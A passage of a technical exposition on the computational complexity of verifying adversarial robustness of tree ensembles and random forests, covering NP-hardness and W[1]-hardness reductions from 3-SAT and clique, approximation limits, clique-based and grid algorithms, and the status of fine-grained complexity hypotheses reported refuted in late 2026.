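*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) used this method to turn any formula with p clauses into a forest. Each clause becomes a tree that votes +1 if the clause is true and −1 if it is false. The forest also has p − 1 single-leaf trees that always vote −1. Class +1 therefore needs p of the 2p − 1 votes, which it can get only if every clause is true. For the three clauses above, the forest has five trees and class +1 needs three votes. If only y₃ is true, clause 2 is false, and class +1 loses by two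 votes to three. With three literals per clause, the trees have depth three, so checking forests of this depth is NP-complete even when each tree has one vote.

*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives the mirror image of this translation, starting from a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of "and" conditions of which at least one must hold. Each of the n conditions becomes a tree that votes +1 if the condition holds, and n − 1 further trees always vote +1. Class +1 therefore gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes, a majority, if any condition holds, and only n − 1 otherwise.

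This reduction also proves that checking robustness is hard. The negation of a 3-SAT formula is a DNF formula, because it is true when all three literals in at least one clause are false. The forest for the negated formula assigns class −1 to exactly the inputs that satisfy the original formula. An attacker who starts from an input of class +1 can therefore evade the forest only by finding a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

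Translating a forest back into a formula can produce a much larger representation. Audemard and colleagues proved that some forests have no equivalent formula of polynomial size, either as a list of clauses or in DNF.

Adding constant trees also works for depth two. Suppose a Max-2-SAT problem has p clauses, of which at least k must be true. If 2k − 1 is larger than p, the reduction adds 2k − 1 − p trees that always vote −1. If 2k − 1 is smaller than p, it adds p − 2k + 1 trees that always vote +1. Class +1 then wins exactly when at least k clauses are true.

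Ordyniak and colleagues published a different proof for trees of this size in 2024. It uses the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k members who are all connected to one another, like the 300 Facebook friends in Fortnow's example. Ordyniak and colleagues gave a fuller version in 2025. Let the network have n members and q pairs who are not connected. The model has one feature per member, and a value above 0.5 means that the member is selected. The forest contains three kinds of trees:

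- for every unconnected pair, n identical trees that vote −1 if both members are selected and +1 otherwise
- for every member, one tree that votes +1 if the member is selected and −1 otherwise
- nq − n + 2k − 1 trees that always vote −1.

This makes 2nq + 2k − 1 trees, so class +1 needs nq + k votes to win. If all the selected members are connected to one another, class +1 gets nq votes from the pair trees and one more for each selected member, so it wins if at least k members are selected. If the selection includes an unconnected pair, class +1 loses at least n of the pair votes. The member trees can add at most n votes, so the total is at most nq, too few to win. The starting input selects nobody and has class −1.

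For example, suppose that a, b and c are all friends, that d is friends only with c, and that k is 3. The unconnected pairs are a and d, and b and d, so the forest has eight pair trees, four member trees and nine constant trees. Class +1 needs 11 of the 21 votes.

| Selected members | Votes from pair trees | Votes from member trees | Total for +1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
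| c and d | 8 | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| a, b and c | 8 | 3 | 11 | +1 |
| a, b, c and d | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

Each tree here has at most five nodes, including leaves. The problem remains hard even if all trees test their features in the same order. Bassan and colleagues extended the result for constant-size trees to weighted votes, measuring distance by the number of changed features. They conclude that making the trees smaller does not make an ensemble easier to analyze, and recommend fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones.

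All these proofs require the number of trees to grow with the size of the problem. A forest built from a 3-SAT formula with 100 clauses has 199 trees, which is common in practice, but today's SAT solvers handle formulas this small almost instantly. The proofs therefore do not show that forests of ordinary size are intractable to analyze. Izza and Marques-Silva also proved that explaining the predictions of random forests is hard, but with a SAT solver they could usually compute an explanation for a forest of realistic size in a fraction of a second, even though each explanation takes a series of solver calls.

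### Why approximation is also hard

In each reduction so far, the hard part is determining whether the model ever outputs the other class. This is rarely in doubt for a trained model, because the training data normally contain examples that the model assigns to each class. The reductions therefore do not rule out that someone who already has one evading input could quickly find the nearest one, or at least estimate the minimal perturbation r* to within a factor of 10.

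Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this for all ensembles, whatever the factor. The following proof is derived here from the 3-SAT ensemble and does not come from the papers above. It adds one distant feature that always changes the class.

Choose any factor α of at least 1. Build the 3-SAT ensemble with the values for "true" and "false" so close together that all assignments lie within distance 1 of the starting input. Then add a feature z, which starts at 0, and a stump that gives

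- 0 if z ≤ 2α
- m² + 1 if z > 2α.

The clause trees can never add up to less than −m², the sum if every clause were false. Any input with z above 2α therefore has class +1, and everyone knows an evading input from the outset. The minimal perturbation depends on the formula:

- If the formula has a solution, r* is at most 1.
- If it has none, every input with z ≤ 2α has class −1, so r* is 2α.

Suppose an algorithm always returns a number between r* and αr*. It would then return at most α if the formula has a solution and at least 2α if it has none. Comparing its answer with α would solve 3-SAT.

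The same holds for lower bounds. A sound verifier that always proved a radius of at least r*/α would prove at least 2 if the formula had no solution and could never prove more than 1 if it had one. So no polynomial-time attack or verifier can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the true radius.

Very large factors do not make the problem easier either. The threshold 2α takes about log₂ α binary digits to write down, so a factor of 2ⁿ adds only about n digits to the model. The reduction also works if all features must lie between 0 and 1, because we can leave the threshold on z at ½ and move the other values closer together.

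The argument works for L-infinity, L1 and L2 distance, and it also applies to the simpler ensembles. For depth two, the ensemble uses the Max-2-SAT trees, and the stump outputs k instead of m² + 1. For majority votes on a 3-SAT formula with p clauses, the ensemble combines the p clause trees with one tree that always votes +1 and p stumps that vote +1 only if z > 2α. It predicts +1 when at least p + 1 of the 2p + 1 trees vote +1, which happens exactly when every clause is true or z > 2α.

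L0 distance needs a different addition, because changing z counts as one change however far z moves. The reduction instead replaces z with N new features and one long tree that outputs m² + 1 if all N exceed their thresholds and 0 otherwise. The attacker then needs at most n changes if the formula has a solution, and exactly N if it has none. Since N can be any fixed power of n, no constant factor is achievable for L0 distance either.

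Fast approximate methods can work well on trained models, but they have no guarantee. The method of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada searches only the boxes that contain at least one data point, so it never searches more boxes than there are data points. For ordinary trees it took less than a second even in their largest experiments, though the changes it finds are larger than the minimal ones. On the ensemble above, if some data points had z above 2α and none represented a solution of the formula, the method would report a distance of at least 2α even if an evading input lay within distance 1.

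## Ensembles of few trees: the link with cliques

The hardness proofs for ensembles need many trees, such as one for every clause of a formula. With only a few trees, an exact algorithm can feasibly go through the combinations of one leaf from each tree. Many combinations contain leaves whose boxes do not overlap, so no input can reach all the leaves in them. Chen and colleagues found the reachable combinations by translating the robustness check into a search for cliques, which are groups of graph nodes that are all connected to one another.

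### The graph of leaves

For an ensemble of K trees, an input x of class −1 and a radius ε under L-infinity distance, the inputs within distance ε of x form a box, called the allowed region. The graph has a node for every leaf whose box meets the allowed region, and an edge between every two leaves whose boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the nodes fall into K groups, one per tree, with no edges inside a group. Such a graph is called K-partite. A clique therefore contains at most one leaf from each tree, and a clique of K leaves contains exactly one from each.

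Any input in the allowed region reaches K leaves, one per tree. Their boxes all contain that input, so the leaves form a clique. The converse needs a proof. In a clique, every two boxes share a point, but it could be a different point for each pair, whereas an input has to lie in all K boxes at once. The three sides of a triangle, for example, meet in pairs but have no point in common. Axis-parallel boxes cannot behave like this:

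If every two boxes in a finite collection overlap, then all of them share a point.

The proof starts with a single feature, where each box is an interval. Let r be the smallest upper edge of any interval, and let J be the interval that ends at r. Any other interval I shares some point p with J, and p is at most r because J ends there. The upper edge of I is at least r, so I contains r too. Hence r lies in all the intervals. With several features, two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap in every feature, so the same argument gives each feature t a number r_t that lies in all the intervals for that feature. The point (r₁, …, r_d) then lies in every box.

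The allowed region is also a box, and it intersects the box of every leaf in the graph. Applying the lemma to the allowed region and the K boxes of a clique gives an input within ε of x that reaches all K leaves. The cliques of K leaves are therefore exactly the combinations of leaves that an allowed input can reach, so an evading input exists exactly when the leaf values of some such clique have a positive sum.

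The proof works for any box, whether or not x is at its center. The box might allow an applicant's income to rise but not fall, for instance, and keep the date of birth fixed. Chen and colleagues also let one feature take any value while holding the others fixed, and found pixels in digit images that could not change the prediction on their own.

### An example with three trees

Consider three trees over two features, the input (5, 5) and radius 3. Each feature may then take any value from 2 to 8.

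| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x₁ ≤ 4 | +2 |
| A2 | x₁ > 4 and x₂ ≤ 9 | −3 |
| A3 | x₁ > 4 and x₂ > 9 | +4 |
| B1 | x₁ ≤ 7 | −2 |
| B2 | x₁ > 7 | +2 |
| C1 | x₂ ≤ 6 | −1 |
| C2 | x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6 | +2 |
| C3 | x₁ ≤ 5 and x₂ > 6 | −2 |

The input reaches A2, B1 and C1, whose sum of −6 puts it in class −1. Inputs reach leaf A3 only if x₂ is above 9, which is outside the allowed region, so the graph contains only the other seven leaves. Of their 16 pairs from different trees, all overlap except A1 with B2, A1 with C2, and B2 with C3. These missing edges rule out five of the 12 combinations of one leaf per tree, leaving seven cliques.

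| Clique | Sum |
|---|---|
| A1, B1, C1 | −1 |
| A1, B1, C3 | −2 |
| A2, B1, C1 | −6 |
| A2, B1, C2 | −3 |
| A2, B1, C3 | −7 |
| A2, B2, C1 | −2 |
| A2, B2, C2 | +1 |

Only the last clique has a positive sum. The smallest upper edge is 8 in both features, so the proof of the lemma gives the common point (8, 8), which reaches A2, B2 and C2. The answer to the check at radius 3 is "yes".

At radius 2, the features range from 3 to 7, and B2 drops out of the graph because it needs x₁ above 7. The five remaining cliques all have negative sums, so the answer is "no" and r* is 2. An algorithm that treated each tree separately could not have settled this, because the attacker's best remaining leaves, A1, B1 and C2, add up to +2 even though A1 and C2 do not overlap.

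### The n^K bound

Chen and colleagues list the cliques by adding one tree at a time. The algorithm starts with a list of the first tree's leaf boxes. For each further tree, it compares every box in the list with every leaf box of the new tree and stores each nonempty overlap in a new list. After the last tree, the list holds one box for each clique. One comparison with a clique's common box is enough to check whether a new leaf can join the clique, whereas in a general graph an algorithm would have to compare the new node with every member.

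If every tree has at most n leaves, the list contains at most n^k boxes after k trees, and adding the k-th tree takes at most n^k comparisons. The total is at most

n² + n³ + … + n^K,

which is less than 2n^K when n is at least 2. This gives the bound of order n^K. Each comparison may involve all d features, a factor that the bound leaves out. In the example at radius 3, four comparisons between trees A and B produce three overlaps, and nine comparisons with tree C produce the seven cliques.

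If no two trees test the same feature, every combination of leaves is reachable and the list has its full length of n^K. Yet such an ensemble is easy to check under L-infinity distance, because the attacker can pick the best leaf in each tree separately. The bound applies to the time needed to list all the combinations, and checking robustness does not always require listing them.

Under L1 and L2 distance the allowed region is not a box, so a clique may not correspond to any permitted input. In the example with an L1 radius of 2.5, leaf B2 is at distance 2 from the input, C2 is at distance 1 and A2 contains the input. All three meet the allowed region and overlap one another, but reaching all three at once requires raising x₁ past 7 and x₂ past 6, a total change of more than 3.

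The n^K bound still holds, because an algorithm can still list the combinations and measure the distance from x to each common box. Ordyniak and colleagues describe an equivalent method that merges the ensemble into one tree. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gets the class that the K original leaves on its path produce together. The merged tree has at most n^K leaves, and the algorithm for a single tree then finds r* under any of the four distances.

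Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations of leaves, which a computer can go through in well under a second. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have only about four times as many leaves, but 8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Even with the same total of 192 leaves, 24 trees of eight leaves have about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations. Going through them at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years.

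A small radius helps because only the leaves that meet the allowed region count towards n. With two such leaves per tree, 24 trees have at most 17 million combinations. For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues stop merging early and accept a lower bound on r*.

### Fixed-parameter tractable, XP and W[1]

For any fixed number of trees K, n^K is a polynomial in n, but each extra tree raises its exponent. With ten trees of 1,000 leaves, n^K is 10³⁰ steps, whereas an algorithm that took 2^K·n² steps would need about a billion. Parameterized complexity theory studies this difference by measuring running time in terms of both the input length s and a separate parameter, which here is K.

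- A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(K)·s^c. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent c is a constant.
- A problem is in the class XP if some algorithm solves it in time s^f(K), so the exponent may grow with K.

The n^K bound therefore puts the robustness check in XP.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. The vertex cover problem is to choose at most k nodes so that every edge has at least one chosen end. An algorithm can take any edge without a chosen end and try each of its ends in turn. Each try uses one of the k choices, so there are at most 2^k branches, and the problem is in FPT. The obvious way to find a clique of k nodes in a graph with n nodes is to try all groups of k nodes, which takes time of order n^k. No known algorithm for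 this problem has an exponent of n that stays constant as k grows.

The class W[1] lies between FPT and XP, and the clique problem is one of its hardest members. A problem is W[1]-hard if the clique problem can be translated into it in FPT time, with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for the clique problem. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, which would mean that FPT and W[1] differ.

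The earlier reduction from cliques to trees of at most five nodes does not meet the condition on the parameter, because the number of trees it produces grows with the size of the whole network. It proves that the check is NP-complete, but not that it is hard for a small number of trees.

### From cliques to trees

The graph of leaves does not prove hardness either, because it translates the check into a clique problem, and easy problems translate into clique problems too. For a single tree, for example, the graph has no edges and the task is to find a clique of one node, which takes linear time. Finding cliques might also be easier in graphs built from leaf boxes than in arbitrary graphs, as it is when the model has few features. A hardness proof has to start from an arbitrary clique problem and build trees that encode it.

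Ordyniak and colleagues did this with a version of the problem called multicoloured clique, which is also W[1]-hard. The members of a network fall into k groups, with no connections inside a group. The question is whether one can choose a member from each group so that all k are connected to one another. The ensemble has one feature per member, and a value above 0.5 means that the member is selected. It contains two kinds of trees:

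- for every two groups, a pair tree that votes +1 if exactly one member of each group is selected and these two are connected, and −1 otherwise
- k(k − 1)/2 − 1 constant trees that always vote −1.

A pair tree tests all the members of its two groups in a fixed order. For each connection between the groups, it has one path to a +1 leaf, along which only the two connected members are selected. Every other input reaches a −1 leaf. If the two groups have g members in total and e connections between them, the tree has at most 2eg + 1 nodes, so the construction takes polynomial time.

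There are k(k − 1)/2 pair trees and k(k − 1)/2 − 1 constant trees, so class +1 wins exactly when every pair tree votes for it. If the network contains a suitable clique, selecting its members makes every pair tree vote +1. Conversely, if every pair tree votes +1, then each group has exactly one selected member. All the trees use the same features, so the selected members are the same for every tree, and every two of these members are connected. The starting input selects nobody and has class −1, so an evading input exists exactly when the clique does.

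For example, let the groups be {a, a′}, {b, b′} and {c, c′}, with connections between a and b, b and c, and a′ and c. The tree for the first two groups tests a, a′, b and b′. Its only path to +1 requires that a and b are selected and a′ and b′ are not. The ensemble has three pair trees and two constant trees, so class +1 needs three of the five votes.

| Selected members | Tree for a and b groups | Tree for b and c groups | Tree for a and c groups | Class |
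|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a, b and c | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| a′, b and c | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| a, a′, b and c | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The first and third trees can never both vote +1, because one requires a to be selected without a′ and the other requires a′ without a. No input therefore makes all three trees vote +1. If a and c were also connected, selecting a, b and c would make all three vote +1, which would change the class.

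The ensemble has k(k − 1) − 1 trees, however large the network is, so the robustness check is W[1]-hard with the number of trees as the parameter. Unless FPT = W[1], no exact algorithm can keep the exponent of the input size in its running time constant as trees are added. The values for "selected" and "not selected" can again be arbitrarily close together, so the hardness holds for every radius under L-infinity, L1 and L2 distance. Under L0 distance, the attacker has to change exactly k features, so the check remains W[1]-hard even if the number of trees and the number of changed features are both parameters.

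Bassan and colleagues give a more compact construction. They number the m members of each group in binary, so that log₂ m true-or-false features identify one member. Every input then selects exactly one member from each group, so the trees no longer have to check this. Each pair of groups has a tree with one leaf for every way of choosing a member from each, and the leaf votes +1 if the two members are connected. For groups of eight, each tree has depth six and 64 leaves.

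### Where the check falls between FPT and XP

W[1]-hardness gives only a lower bound on the difficulty. Bassan and colleagues classified two versions of the problem more precisely. In the first, the task is to decide whether the prediction stays the same however a given set of features changes, with the other features fixed. This problem is coW[1]-complete. The "co" means the same as in coNP, since a "yes" now means that no evading input exists.

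They show that the problem is no harder than this by translating it into the clique problem. The translation first removes every branch that contradicts the fixed features. It then builds a graph from only the leaves that vote for the attacker's class, and joins leaves of different trees if their paths do not conflict. In a majority vote among an odd number K of trees, the attacker needs (K + 1)/2 of these leaves to form a clique, and the other trees can vote either way. If the votes have different weights, the translation goes through every set of trees with enough combined weight. There are at most 2^K such sets, a factor that FPT allows.

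The same argument works for the L-infinity check, because its allowed region is also a box. For majority votes, deciding whether an evading input exists within a given L-infinity distance is therefore W[1]-complete, which means that by this measure it is exactly as hard as finding a clique.

The second version asks for the smallest number of features whose change can alter the prediction, which is r* under L0 distance. Bassan and colleagues proved that this problem is W[1]-hard and belongs to W[P], a larger class that also lies inside XP. Its exact position between W[1] and W[P] is open. Membership in W[1] requires translating the problem into a logical circuit of constant depth, with a parameter that depends only on K. The circuit must also count the changed features, and constant depth is too little for this because the permitted number of changes can be much larger than the number of trees.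 W[P] allows circuits of any depth.

Both versions become fixed-parameter tractable if the number of leaves per tree is also bounded, even if the number of features is not. With at most eight leaves per tree, for example, there are at most 8^K combinations, a number that depends only on the parameter. Bounding the size of the trees alone is not enough, since the check is NP-complete for forests of many five-node trees.

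Ordyniak and colleagues proved a stronger result for majority votes over true-or-false features. Their result requires bounds only on the number of trees and, in each tree, the number of leaves for whichever class has fewer. For example, a fraud detector might qualify if each tree had three leaves for fraud and thousands for legitimate payments. The proof translates the ensemble into a logical circuit and applies a general theorem about circuits with a simple structure.

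Fixed-parameter tractability does not guarantee a practical running time. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, the factor 8^K is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The result is useful when the number of trees is also small.

Even so, the check takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, whereas Bassan and colleagues proved that both versions of the question are already hard for two linear models, which classify an input by a weighted sum of its features. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target T. Roughly, one model tests whether the selected numbers add up to at least T and the other whether they add up to at most T, so both conditions hold only if the sum is exactly T.

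### How fast the exponent must grow

W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent must grow with the number of trees, K, but not that it must grow as fast as K. A standard method for finding cliques lowers the exponent somewhat. It divides the trees into three equal groups and lists the reachable combinations of leaves within each group, of which there are at most n^(K/3). It then joins two combinations from different groups if their common boxes overlap. By the lemma, three combinations that are all joined to one another give a reachable combination of all K leaves. Fast matrix multiplication can find such a triangle among N nodes in fewer than N^2.38 steps, so the search takes about n^(0.8K) steps. For voting trees, an algorithm can repeat the search for each of the at most 2^K ways in which the trees could produce the attacker's class.

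Until recently, the exponential-time hypothesis seemed to limit how much further the exponent could fall. *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* (2022) explains that, under this hypothesis, no algorithm can improve on brute-force search for a clique of k nodes by more than a constant factor in the exponent. *Improved Hardness of Approximating k-Clique under ETH* (2023) states the same limit for graphs already split into k groups, the form the reduction to trees uses.

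The reduction turns k groups into about k² trees, which weakens this limit. It would have ruled out only exponents that grow more slowly than √K. For example, a clique problem with ten groups produces 89 trees. The hypothesis would have implied an exponent of order 10 for the check, far below the simple listing algorithm's exponent of 89.

Starting the reduction from a different problem could have narrowed this gap. The reduction needs so many trees because it compares every pair of groups. *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024) proved a nearly optimal lower bound on running time, under the same hypothesis, for problems with k variables and a number of constraints proportional to k. If each constraint involves a fixed number of variables, a single tree can encode it, so the number of trees grows only in proportion to k.

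These limits lost their basis in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. According to Molter, Anthropic independently found a 3-SAT algorithm fast enough to refute it later that month. The W[1]-hardness of the check is unaffected because it depends only on the weaker assumption that FPT and W[1] differ.

Molter uses this weaker assumption to replace running-time limits derived from the hypothesis. The new proofs encode the choice of a clique in few bits, so that a sufficiently fast algorithm for another problem would give an FPT algorithm for cliques. Others have looked for a new hypothesis, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites one proposal, the k × k Clique Hypothesis. For tree ensembles, W[1]-hardness alone implies only that the exponent must grow with K if FPT and W[1] differ, which is consistent with growth as slow as log K.

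## Ensembles over few features and attacks on few features

An ensemble of a few trees is feasible to check because it has few combinations of leaves. Having few features also helps. Chen and colleagues gave a bound of order (2Kn)^d for K trees with at most n leaves each, where d is the number of features. Because d is the exponent, the bound suits a credit model with hundreds of trees but only three or four inputs.

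An attack may change only a few features of a model that has many. A spammer who can change only three words of a message, for example, changes three features of a model that may test thousands. A bound with the model's number of features in the exponent is useless in this case, so such attacks need another algorithm.

### A grid of cells

Suppose the trees together use m_t different thresholds for feature t. These cut the feature's range into m_t + 1 intervals. Choosing one interval for each feature gives a box called a cell, and there are (m₁ + 1) × … × (m_d + 1) cells. All inputs in a cell have the same outcome in every test, so they reach the same leaf in each tree and get the same sum.

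An exact algorithm can therefore run the model once per cell and compute the distance from x to each cell of the other class, as the single-tree algorithm does for leaf boxes. The smallest of these distances is r*. This works for all four distance measures.

K trees with n leaves each have K(n − 1) splits in total. The number of cells is largest when every feature has the same number of thresholds, so it is at most (K(n − 1)/d + 1)^d. For fixed d, this bound is polynomial in K and n.

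The three trees in the last section's first example split x₁ at 4, 5 and 7 and x₂ at 6 and 9. The grid has 4 × 3 = 12 cells, with these sums:

| | x₂ ≤ 6 | 6 < x₂ ≤ 9 | x₂ > 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 < x₁ ≤ 5 | −6 | −7 | 0 |
| 5 < x₁ ≤ 7 | −6 | −3 | +4 |
| x₁ > 7 | −2 | +1 | +8 |

The input (6, 5) has sum −6 and class −1. Three cells have class +1, and their gaps from the input are (1, 1) for the cell with sum +1, (0, 4) for the cell with sum +4 and (1, 4) for the cell with sum +8. The cell with sum +1 is nearest under L-infinity, L1 and L2 distance, where r* is 1, 2 and about 1.41 respectively. The cell with sum +4 is nearest under L0 distance because an attacker can reach it by changing only x₂.

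### Boxicity

Chen and colleagues derived their bound from the graph of leaves. The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which one can draw every node as an axis-parallel box so that two boxes overlap exactly when their nodes are connected. Each leaf is already a box in d dimensions, so the leaf graph has boxicity at most d.

A clique is maximal if no other node can be added to it. A graph with m nodes can have as many as 3^(m/3) maximal cliques, but Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan (2010) proved that a graph of boxicity d has only O((2m)^d). They also showed how to find the clique with the largest total weight in O((2m)^d) time. The leaf graph has at most Kn nodes, so both bounds become O((2Kn)^d).

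The lemma about overlapping boxes leads to a similar bound. In its proof, taking the smallest upper edge in each feature among the boxes in a clique gives a point common to all of them. With m boxes there are at most m upper edges per feature, so there are at most m^d such points. Two maximal cliques cannot share a point, since all the boxes that contain it belong to the same clique, so there are at most m^d maximal cliques. In a tree ensemble, these points are upper corners of grid cells, so counting cliques is another version of the argument that counts cells.

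### The deepest point in a set of boxes

Some methods are faster than the grid. Every input lies in exactly one leaf box of each tree, so f(x) is the total value of the leaf boxes that contain x. Under L-infinity distance, the attacker must find the point in the allowed region where this total is largest. This is an instance of the weighted depth problem in computational geometry, which is to find a point that maximizes the total weight of the boxes containing it, given N weighted boxes. Here N is at most Kn. If some leaf values are negative, adding a constant to every leaf of a tree can make them nonnegative without changing which point is best, because it raises all sums equally.

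For majority votes, it is enough to count the boxes of leaves that vote for the attacker's class, which gives the unweighted depth problem.

The translation also works in reverse, because a tree with at most 2d splits can output a box's weight inside the box and 0 outside it. For a fixed number of features, checking an ensemble and finding the deepest point are therefore equally hard up to a constant factor.

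With two features, a sweep from left to right finds the deepest point:

1. Sort the edges of the boxes in x₁.
2. Keep a list with one entry per x₂ interval, which holds the total value of the boxes that cover this interval at the current x₁.
3. Move through the x₁ edges in increasing order. Where a box begins, add its value to the entries in its x₂ range. Where a box ends, subtract its value.
4. After all the updates at one threshold, note the largest entry.

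In the example, the successive lists are the rows of the table. At x₁ = 5, leaf C3 (value −2) ends and leaf C2 (value +2) begins. Both leaves require x₂ > 6, so only the last two entries rise by 4. The list changes from (−6, −7, 0) to (−6, −3, +4).

Updating the entries one by one can take as long as filling in the grid. With a balanced binary tree over the list, each update takes about log N steps and the largest entry is kept at the root, so the whole sweep takes time of order N log N.

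For more features, *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (Gorbachev and Künnemann, 2023) reports that the best algorithms take about N^(d/2) steps, and credits them to Overmars and Yap (1991) and Timothy Chan (2013). These algorithms were designed for Klee's measure problem, which is to compute the volume of the union of N boxes. *Depth Distribution in High Dimensions* (2017) notes that all the techniques for this problem can also compute the maximum depth.

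Overmars and Yap's central idea was to divide the space into regions where every remaining box is a slab, meaning that only one feature limits it within the region. Because each slab depends on a single feature, one can find the deepest point in a region by choosing the best value of each feature separately and adding up the results. This takes linear time once the edges are sorted, and there are far fewer regions than grid cells.

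For 100 trees with eight leaves each, N is 800. The table compares the three quantities, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Features | (2Kn)^d | Largest possible number of cells | N^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 800 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10³² | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10⁶⁴ | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |

Five features are manageable but 20 are not, although even the count in the last row is far below the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of leaves. The depth algorithms require the allowed region to be a box. Under L1 and L2 distance it isn't one, so the grid remains the simplest exact method for those distances.

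### Why the exponent grows with the number of features

If the exponent in an algorithm's running time stayed constant as the number of features d grew, the check would be fixed-parameter tractable in d. Timothy Chan's reduction from cliques to boxes rules out such an algorithm unless FPT = W[1], and the reduction is easy to restate in terms of trees.

Start from the multicoloured clique problem with k groups of m members. The model has one feature per group. Its m − 1 thresholds divide the feature's range into m intervals, one per member, so every input selects exactly one member of each group. The ensemble consists of

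- for every two members of different groups who are not connected, a tree that outputs −1 if the input selects both and 0 otherwise
- one single-leaf tree that outputs ½.

The sum is ½ minus the number of unconnected pairs among the selected members. It is positive exactly when they form a clique. Any selection can serve as the starting input, and if it is already a clique, no search is needed. As in the earlier reductions, placing the thresholds close together extends the proof to every positive L-infinity radius.

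Each tree has at most four splits, and the model has only k features. Checking robustness is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of features, even for trees with five leaves. Bringmann (2013), in *Bringing Order to Special Cases of Klee's Measure Problem*, reports the same kind of hardness for Klee's measure problem and extends it to special cases, such as when all boxes are cubes.

### How fast the exponent must grow

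For a fixed k, the reduction produces N boxes, where N is of order m². An algorithm that finds the deepest point in N^(d/2) steps then finds a clique in about m^k steps, which is no better than trying every selection, but one with a smaller exponent would be faster. Chan concluded that N^(d/2) is optimal for combinatorial algorithms, which Gorbachev and Künnemann describe roughly as those that avoid the algebra behind fast matrix multiplication.

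This bound assumes that no combinatorial algorithm for finding cliques saves a fixed power of the running time. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) speeds up an operation that finds cliques of three nodes, but by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't contradict the assumption.

Algebraic algorithms are faster than exhaustive search for ordinary cliques, so bounds that cover all algorithms had to start from harder problems. AI-assisted work in the autumn of 2026 refuted most of the hypotheses those bounds relied on.

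For weighted boxes, the lower bound came from the Weighted k-Clique Hypothesis, which stated that exhaustive search is essentially optimal for finding a clique with a given or extreme total weight. This implied that N^(d/2) is optimal for weighted depth. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis, along with the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had found.

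For unweighted boxes, and so for majority votes, the bounds rely on the difficulty of finding hypercliques. In a 3-uniform hypergraph, each connection joins three nodes instead of two, and a hyperclique is a set of nodes in which every three are connected. Gorbachev and Künnemann let each coordinate of a point encode several nodes, like the digits of a number. A box can then exclude all points whose coordinates begin with certain digits, such as the digits for three unconnected nodes. If exhaustive search is the fastest way to find hypercliques, finding the deepest point takes about N^1.5 steps for three features, which matches the known algorithms, and at least N^1.90 for four and N^2.22 for five.

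*The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, November 2026) gives an algorithm that finds hypercliques of four nodes in O(n^3.957) steps instead of n⁴. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes the hypothesis for larger connections as well, and lists the bounds for Klee's measure problem among those that have lost their basis. If the new four-node algorithm were optimal, the bound for three features would fall only from N^1.5 to about N^1.48. There is no particular reason to think it is optimal, though, and Chan and colleagues note that an ideal matrix multiplication algorithm would lower the exponent from 3.957 to 3.8.

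A less precise bound, that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which is also false. The k × k Clique Hypothesis could replace that hypothesis. It states that, in networks of k groups with k members each, no algorithm can decide in 2^o(k log k) steps whether there is a clique with one member from each group. Trying all k^k selections takes 2^(k log k) steps. Molter reports that Szeider showed this hypothesis rules out any algorithm for k-cliques whose exponent grows more slowly than k. By the reduction above, it also rules out any algorithm for box depth whose exponent grows more slowly than d.

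| Lower bound | Applies to | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(d/2) | weighted boxes | Weighted k-Clique Hypothesis | refuted |
| N^1.5, N^1.90 and N^2.22 for d = 3, 4 and 5 | unweighted boxes | 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis | refuted |
| N^(d/2) | combinatorial algorithms only | Combinatorial k-Clique Hypothesis | open |
| exponent proportional to d | all algorithms | exponential-time hypothesis | refuted |
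| exponent proportional to d | all algorithms | k × k Clique Hypothesis | open |
| exponent grows with d | all algorithms | FPT ≠ W[1] | open |

A bound of about N^(d/3) is also doubtful. It assumed that the known algorithms for ordinary cliques are optimal, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* cites a November 2026 paper by Vassilevska Williams and Zamir titled *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*.

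None of the refutations gives a faster way to find the deepest point, because the reductions turn clique problems into box problems, not the other way around. But they remove the main reason for believing that N^(d/2) cannot be improved. For one or two features, no algorithm can be much faster, since reading the model already takes about N steps.

### Attacks that change few features

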